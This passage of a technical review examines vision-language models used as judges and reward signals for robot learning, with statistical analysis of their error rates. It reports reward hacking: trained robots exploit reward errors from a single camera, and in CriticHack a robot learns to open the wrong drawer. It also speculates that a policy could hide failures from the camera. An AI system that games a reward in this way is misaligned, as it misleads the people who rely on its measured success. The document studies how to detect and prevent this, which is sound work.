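
#### R2S-Eval

In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried to replace hardware trials with simulated videos judged by a VLM. They used a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, seven tabletop tasks such as stacking blocks, and six policies. Each policy had two versions, one trained on real recordings and one on simulated recordings. They scanned most of the objects in 3D, gave the simulated cameras the same positions and lenses as the real ones, and matched the simulated robot's joints to the physical robot's.

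Each policy attempted each task 20 times in the real world and 200 times in simulation. For a given task and policy, the real and simulated success rates differed by an average of 2.1 points, and the six policies ranked in the same order overall.

That agreement is closer than it should be. With 20 attempts, a policy that truly succeeds 60% of the time will often succeed in 10 or 14 of them by luck. For the three stronger policies, random variation should produce an average gap of about 9 points even if the simulator were perfect, but the published gap is 2.5. Wang and colleagues describe random starting positions and separately run trials, which would not explain such a small gap. Until another group repeats the experiment, it would be unwise to expect a calibrated simulator to match hardware this closely.

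The VLM's part of the method works in two steps:

1. The VLM receives a video and the task, and writes a description of how smoothly the robot moved, whether its actions flowed together, how far it got and how well it controlled its force.
2. The VLM receives the descriptions of two anonymous videos that start from the same situation, and answers "A" or "B" for the better one.

A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then turns thousands of these preference labels into one strength per policy. If policy *i* has strength *b*ᵢ and policy *j* has strength *b*ⱼ,

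probability that *i*'s video is preferred = *b*ᵢ / (*b*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)

With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, for example, the policies X-VLA and π₀ had strengths of 34.5 and 24.6, so the model predicts that X-VLA's video beats π₀'s 58% of the time. On the real robot, X-VLA succeeded in 65.7% of attempts and π₀ in 53.6%.

Eight open VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged six policies. The rank correlation between the resulting policy order and the real success rates averaged 0.957. Swapping two adjacent policies in a perfect ranking gives 0.943, so the VLMs made at most about one such mistake on average. But the test was easy, because three policies succeeded more than half the time and the other three at most 7% of the time. Even a weak judge should separate those two groups.

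To check the VLMs' individual verdicts against human judgment, three people compared 200 pairs drawn from the same simulated videos. The table shows how often the VLMs' choices matched the human majority on the calibrated simulation and on LIBERO, which does not copy a particular real set-up.

| Judge | LIBERO | Calibrated simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 85.0% | 88.5% |
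| Gemma 3 12B | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.0% | 92.0% |
| Average of all eight | 82.9% | 90.9% |

(The paper gives the last average as 91.9%, but its eight separate figures average 90.9%.)

This is good agreement. About a third of the pairs compared a success with a failure, and the rest had the same outcome on both sides. Even if the VLMs got every success-failure pair right, they must have matched people on at least 86% of the same-outcome pairs in the calibrated simulation. The three people were unanimous on about 80% of the pairs, so on average each person agreed with the majority, which included their own vote, about 93% of the time.

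The two columns also show that a judge's score in one simulation may be a poor predictor of its score in another. The average rose by 8 points from LIBERO to the calibrated scenes, probably because the six policies differed more there and the pairs were easier to tell apart. The rankings of the eight judges in the two simulations were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.1. Gemma 3 4B was the worst of the eight on LIBERO and tied for second in the calibrated simulation. Much of the change in ranking is noise, since most of the judges are within a few points of one another and each score comes from 200 pairs. A laboratory's own test could realistically be the same size, so its ranking could be just as noisy.

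In these comparisons, the people and the VLMs all judged simulated videos, and the real robot supplied only the success rates. Wang and colleagues therefore provide evidence that a judge can rank policies usefully from a well-matched simulator, but not that the same judge would choose correctly between two videos from the physical robot's cameras.

#### RobotArena ∞

*RobotArena ∞* aims to do this without scanning objects by hand. From a recorded demonstration, its software estimates the camera's position, builds 3D models of the objects, and fills in the background behind them. The developers made about a hundred simulated scenes this way and ran six policies in them.

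People and a VLM ranked the six policies separately. Crowd workers watched pairs of simulated videos and had to write down why they preferred one, which gave 8,749 comparisons on the scenes rebuilt from BridgeData V2. The VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, estimated progress in each frame, and the average over the last 30% of frames became the video's score. The two rankings were identical. Two random rankings would match once in 720 tries on average, so the VLM's scores follow people's preferences when averaged over many videos.

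That result doesn't transfer easily to a physical robot, where the VLM would lack the simulator's record of object positions and contacts. Testing the VLM on the images alone would show how much of the agreement depends on that record, and the simulated scenes needed for the test already exist.

The developers also checked the simulator against a real robot, using one task and three policies. Two policies put a carrot on a plate both in simulation and in reality, and the third repeatedly failed to grasp it in both. When one of three policies fails in each setting, it will be the same policy by chance one time in three. The developers explain that a proper comparison would require physically rebuilding the datasets' original scenes, which is very difficult.

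Even two simulations of the same kind of scene gave different absolute results. All the policies scored substantially higher on the four BridgeData V2 scenes in SimplerEnv than on the 70 scenes that *RobotArena ∞* built from the same dataset. *RobotArena ∞* suggests that SimplerEnv's small selection of scenes makes policies look better than they are. A small selection could also make a vision-language model's judgments look more accurate than they are, for example if most objects are in the open, where they are easier to judge than behind the gripper.

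#### A test with existing recordings

Wang and colleagues already have much of what they would need to test the VLM judges directly. Their real robot made 840 attempts with known outcomes, and their simulated robot made 8,400 attempts at the same tasks, with matching cameras. If they kept videos of the real attempts, they could run the same eight VLMs on both sets and compare the judges' accuracy and ranking.

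They also replayed 3,525 real demonstrations in the simulator, sending the simulated robot the same joint commands, and kept the 3,445 replays that succeeded. With these pairs, one could measure how often a VLM labels a real success as a failure but labels its simulated copy correctly. The pairs include no failed attempts, so one could not measure the more dangerous error, in which a VLM labels a simulated failure correctly but labels the real one as a success.

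## What do these errors do to a trained robot, and how can a camera set-up be checked first?

A robot in early training fails most of its attempts, so even a fairly accurate VLM will produce many false success labels. Some of these errors only slow training. Others recur whenever the robot reaches a particular state, and training can teach the robot to reach that state.

### How many success labels are correct?

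Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and 200 of them succeed. A VLM labels 77% of the successes and 77% of the failures correctly, which is about the level of the best model on FailBench. It then labels 154 of the 200 successes as successful, but also 184 of the 800 failures. Only 154 of the 338 clips labeled successful, or 46%, show a success. A policy trained to imitate those clips would learn from more failures than successes.

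If *p* is the robot's true success rate, *s* the share of successes that the model recognizes and *f* the share of failures it recognizes, then

correct share of success labels = *p* · *s* / (*p* · *s* + (1 - *p*)(1 - *f*))

With *s* and *f* both at 0.77, the result depends heavily on the robot:

| True success rate | Success labels that are correct | Failure labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
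| 5% | 15% | 98% |
| 20% | 46% | 93% |
| 50% | 77% | 77% |
| 80% | 93% | 46% |

Benchmarks tend to include roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so their scores roughly correspond to the 50% row. A new policy is usually nearer the top of the table.

One remedy is to keep only the clips that two different models both label successful. Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it were both wrong on 27% of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged. If each model is right 77% of the time, both are wrong on about 10% of all attempts, compared with 5% if their errors were independent. If 20% of attempts truly succeed and the overlap is the same for successes and failures, requiring agreement raises the share of kept clips that are true successes from 46% to about 62%. It also discards 36% of the true successes, compared with 23% when using one model.

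Keeping only the highest-scoring attempts can work even better. Liang, Lin and colleagues ranked attempts by final score and kept the top tenth. When they used Robometer's scores, all the attempts they kept were fully complete, and with GPT-6.1 Sol's scores, 87% were. VLAC-8B's scores did no better than random choice, with 40% complete against 47%. The robots in that test succeeded far more often than 20% of the time, which makes selection easier.

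### Models that lean toward "success"

Two models with the same balanced accuracy can produce very different training data. In the *OSCAR* test, GPT-5 recognized 66% of successes and 90% of failures. If it labeled attempts by a robot that succeeds 20% of the time, 62% of its success labels would be correct. A model that recognized 90% of successes and 66% of failures would have the same balanced accuracy, 0.78, but only 40% of its success labels would be correct.

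Swapped figures like these would result from a tendency to treat doubtful evidence as success. Navasardyan and colleagues found this tendency when they read errors made mostly by Gemma-4-31B-it. In one recording, a toy ended up at the mouth of a drawer. The model's reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer, and the verdict was still "success". In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl, which was empty. The model also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

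These examples come from the same informal inspection as the grapes example, but Navasardyan and colleagues did measure the length of the reasoning. Gemma-4-31B-it wrote an average of 1,868 characters before a wrong answer and 1,464 before a right one, so too little reasoning doesn't seem to explain the errors. Hard recordings probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, or what would happen if the same model reasoned for longer about the same clip.

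Gemini 3 Flash shows some sign of the same lean. On the FailBench source that contains only failures, it recognized 12 of the 30 failures in the main comparison and 17 in a later run with more repeatable settings. Gemma-4-31B-it recognized 22 in the main comparison. But the results of GPT-5 and RoboFAC-7B show that not every model leans this way. Anyone who uses a VLM as a judge needs to measure *s* and *f* separately on their own recordings.

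### Errors that repeat from one viewpoint

Suppose a robot is learning to stack one cube on another, and its reward depends on images from a single camera. From the camera position in the earlier projection example, a cube standing on the table 7 cm behind the other looks almost the same as a stacked one. If the VLM labels that arrangement "success", the robot gets the reward every time it puts the cube there, which is easier than balancing it on the other cube.

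Random errors don't have this effect. If the model mislabels a random 23% of failures, every type of failure gets the same average reward, and a real success still gets a higher one.

The difference can be calculated for training methods that penalize a policy for moving far from its starting point. With the usual penalty, and if the policy can exchange any outcome for any other, the best policy satisfies

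new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(average reward / *β*)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The table uses *β* = 0.25 and two judges that each recognize 77% of successes and 77% of failures before training. One makes random errors. The other makes many of its errors on the cube that only looks stacked.

| Outcome | Share before training | Reward, random errors | Share after | Reward, viewpoint errors | Share after |
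|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube stacked | 20% | 0.77 | 68% | 0.77 | 47% |
| Cube behind, looks stacked | 10% | 0.23 | 4% | 0.90 | 40% |
| Any other failure | 70% | 0.23 | 28% | 0.13 | 13% |

With viewpoint errors, the true success rate more than doubles, so the training appears to work. But the robot now also places the cube behind the other one in 40% of its attempts. Although the judge itself has not changed, its balanced accuracy has fallen from 0.77 to 0.53, because most of the remaining failures are of the kind it gets wrong. It recognizes only 29% of the remaining failures.

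Something very similar happened in real training runs, although the error was about the object, not the viewpoint. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's success probability as the reward. Over five runs, the success rate rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the drawers, success rose 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

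An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was an opened upper drawer. Most of the other failures showed little progress and were easy to recognize, which kept the average high.

Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical Franka arm. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, and the policies trained with Robometer did so in 24.2%. Their success rate also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer errors. Policies trained with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, showed the same pattern in simulation.

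A good result on a general benchmark may not give much protection. RRM-Bench-1K includes 34 failed executions in which the robot's movements had no effect or broke a condition of the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that VLAC-8B gave 72% of these a final score as high as that of the median completed attempt. Robometer did so for only 9%, yet it is the model that rewarded the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues propose a test that needs only recordings of the starting policy. For each kind of failure, they compare its average reward with that of the attempts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, training should make it more common. Before training on a stacking task with a decoy cube, they used this rule to predict which of three arrangements the robot would exploit. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

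The same reasoning should apply to failures that look finished from one camera, but no published experiment seems to have tested this directly. The *MARVL* policies don't show whether it does, because the simulator's true success signal would have discouraged the robot from exploiting such failures. A second camera should help, because a robot could then earn a false reward only in states that look finished from both cameras. This wouldn't hold if the model went by whichever view looks most like success.

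### Asking only about selected moments

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, tried to reduce labeling errors by choosing the moment that the VLM judges. They call this key-observation gating. For each attempt, the method works as follows:

1. A video generator, fine-tuned on three to five expert recordings, receives the attempt's first image and produces a video of the task succeeding.
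2. A small image encoder compares each new camera image with the later frames of that video. If no image reaches a cosine similarity of 0.95, the attempt gets no success reward and the software never queries the VLM.
3. Otherwise, the software selects the most similar image once the attempt is over.
4. GPT-5.5 receives the instruction, the first image, the last frame of the generated video and the selected image. It answers 1 for success or 0 for failure.

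The robot also gets a smaller reward for resembling the generated video, which guides it before it has succeeded for the first time.

To justify the design, Liu and colleagues tested the VLM on still images of a simulated faucet. They used ten successes and ten failures with the arm close to the expert's final pose, and ten of each with the arm elsewhere.

| Images | Successes judged correctly | Failures judged correctly |
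|---|---|---|
| Near the expert's final pose, with reference images | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Near the expert's final pose, without reference images | 42% of both kinds together | |
| Away from that pose | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In the last row, the model answered "failure" for eight images of each kind, so its balanced accuracy was 0.50 and its answers contained no information about the faucet. This lean toward "failure" is the opposite of the one in FailBench. The model may have compared each image with a picture of the finished task and treated the different arm position as a sign that the task was unfinished. For several other tasks, such as closing a door, the published prompt includes an instruction to ignore the arm's position. The faucet prompts don't, and adding it might improve the result.

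These test sets are so small that a model with only about 70% accuracy could plausibly get ten out of ten. The 42% can't come from a single pass over 20 images, since that would mean 8.4 correct answers, so it is either an average over several runs or a mistake. Neither set contains images in which the arm blocks the faucet, so there is no accuracy figure for them, although avoiding such images is one of the method's aims.

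The evidence from training is broader. On 12 simulated tasks, policies trained with this method outperformed those trained with five existing VLM-based rewards, including Robometer and RoboReward. The policies did worse when the VLM judged each attempt's final image instead of the selected one, and *Demo2Reward*'s policies also did worse with labels based on the last frame alone. On three tasks with a physical Franka arm and one camera, success rates rose during training and people had to intervene less often. The results appear only as curves, and the method differs from the existing ones in several ways besides the choice of image.

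Selecting the image most similar to success could make a robot exploit a viewpoint more. If the robot puts an apple on a plate and then knocks it off, the selected image may be from before the apple fell. In the cube example, the image in which the rear cube looks stacked would likely be selected. Gating deals with awkward arm poses and probably with blocked views, but the final judgment is still limited by what that one camera shows.

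### A check for one robot

Before using a VLM's labels for training, a laboratory can test its camera set-up in about a day. The procedure below combines the published experiments, but no study has validated it as a whole.

1. Film about 200 attempts by the policy that training will start from, with two cameras running at once. If the policy succeeds only 20% of the time, 40 successes give a margin of about 13 points either way on *s*, so it is worth adding more successes and using the formula above to correct for the true success rate.
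2. Have someone who watched the attempts in person label them. Ask a second person to label them from exactly the images the VLM will receive, at the same size, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer.
3. Have the VLM label every attempt from each camera with 5, 8, 16 and 32 frames, using the same prompt throughout. Run one of these eight settings twice.
4. For each setting, calculate *s*, *f* and the correct share of success labels at the robot's expected success rate.
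5. Sort the false success labels by what went wrong. A kind of failure that gets them mostly from one camera is a likely target for exploitation.

This takes 1,800 queries. The second person's labels distinguish errors caused by missing evidence from errors caused by the model's inconsistent reading. Missing evidence calls for moving or adding a camera, while a different model, fine-tuning or cropping may reduce inconsistent reading.

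Suppose the VLM's labels from the two cameras compare with the human labels like this:

| | Right from camera B | Wrong from camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Right from camera A | 136 | 22 |
| Wrong from camera A | 8 | 34 |

The VLM is right on 158 attempts (79%) from camera A and 144 (72%) from camera B. As in the comparison of filmed and rendered clips, only the 30 attempts on which the verdict changed count. If each change were a fair coin toss, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would be

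2 × P(at most 8 heads in 30 tosses) ≈ 0.016

This is the exact McNemar test, which Navasardyan and colleagues used for cropping. Treating the two sets of labels as if they came from different attempts would ignore how many attempts are easy or hard from both sides, and would give a p-value of about 0.10. The 7-point advantage is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 12 points.

The laboratory should decide which comparison matters before it looks at the results. If it compares one setting with the seven others, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck can reach about 30%.

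The number of changed verdicts also matters. With a split of 15 to 15, both cameras would be equally accurate, but 15% of the labels would still depend on the choice of camera. The repeated run shows how many verdicts change even with the same camera. Liang, Lin and colleagues made this comparison on 18 clips with seven models that take several views. Agreement between runs on whether progress was rising or falling was 10 to 49 points lower when a different camera came first than when the same input was repeated.

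The check should continue during training, because the robot's failures change. One inexpensive way is to keep camera B out of the reward and have the VLM label some new attempts from it. If the success rate keeps rising in the labels from camera A but stalls in those from camera B, the robot may be learning to look successful from camera A. A person can then watch a few attempts on which the labels disagree.

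### Letting the model answer "cannot tell"

A VLM that could decline to judge a blocked view would give fewer but more accurate labels. Suppose that in the opening example the model is guessing on 300 of the 1,000 attempts and is right 77% of the time overall, which means it is right on about 89% of the other 700. If it answered "cannot tell" on exactly those 300, and they included the same share of successes as the rest, it would label 124 successes and 64 failures as successes. About 66% of its success labels would then be correct, instead of 46%.

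The closest test is in *ProgressLM*, where a model can answer "N/A" instead of giving a progress estimate. Zhang and colleagues made unanswerable questions by changing either the demonstration or the image so that the two no longer matched. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a mismatch is different from a missing view. A model might notice that the demonstration shows a cup and the image shows a bowl, but still guess at progress when the arm hides the cup.

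Models also sometimes refuse when they shouldn't. When the images came from the same camera as the demonstration, Intern3.5-VL-38B refused 0.5% of the answerable questions, but with a different camera it refused 51.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's refusals rose from 0.4% to 13.4%, and GPT-5's from zero to 1.8%. Some models evidently refuse because the angle is unfamiliar, even when the image contains the answer. With the prompt that asks for the closest key frame first, Intern3.5-VL-38B's refusals with a different camera fell to about 1%.

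It is unclear how well the newest general-purpose models would do, because they could not decline to answer in RRM-Bench-1K. Its prompts required a direction or a number for every observation, and one included an instruction to choose the best-supported direction when the evidence was ambiguous. The benchmark labels 715 videos as having sufficient evidence, 374 as having partial evidence and 28 as having insufficient evidence. Adding a "cannot tell" option to the prompt and rerunning the models would show how often they use it correctly, although the estimate for videos with insufficient evidence, the most important group, would be rough because there are only 28.

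How the training software handles a "cannot tell" judgment also affects what the robot learns. When filtering data, the software can drop the clip. When the judgment is used to set a reward, the choice is harder. If unclear attempts get the average reward, hiding the outcome earns more than visibly failing, and a weak policy could learn to block the camera with its arm. If they get zero, the robot has no reason to hide a failure, but it also gets nothing for a success the camera didn't capture, so it may learn to move its arm aside at the end. That could be useful where the task allows it. Otherwise, the software could use a second camera's view for those attempts or send them to a person.
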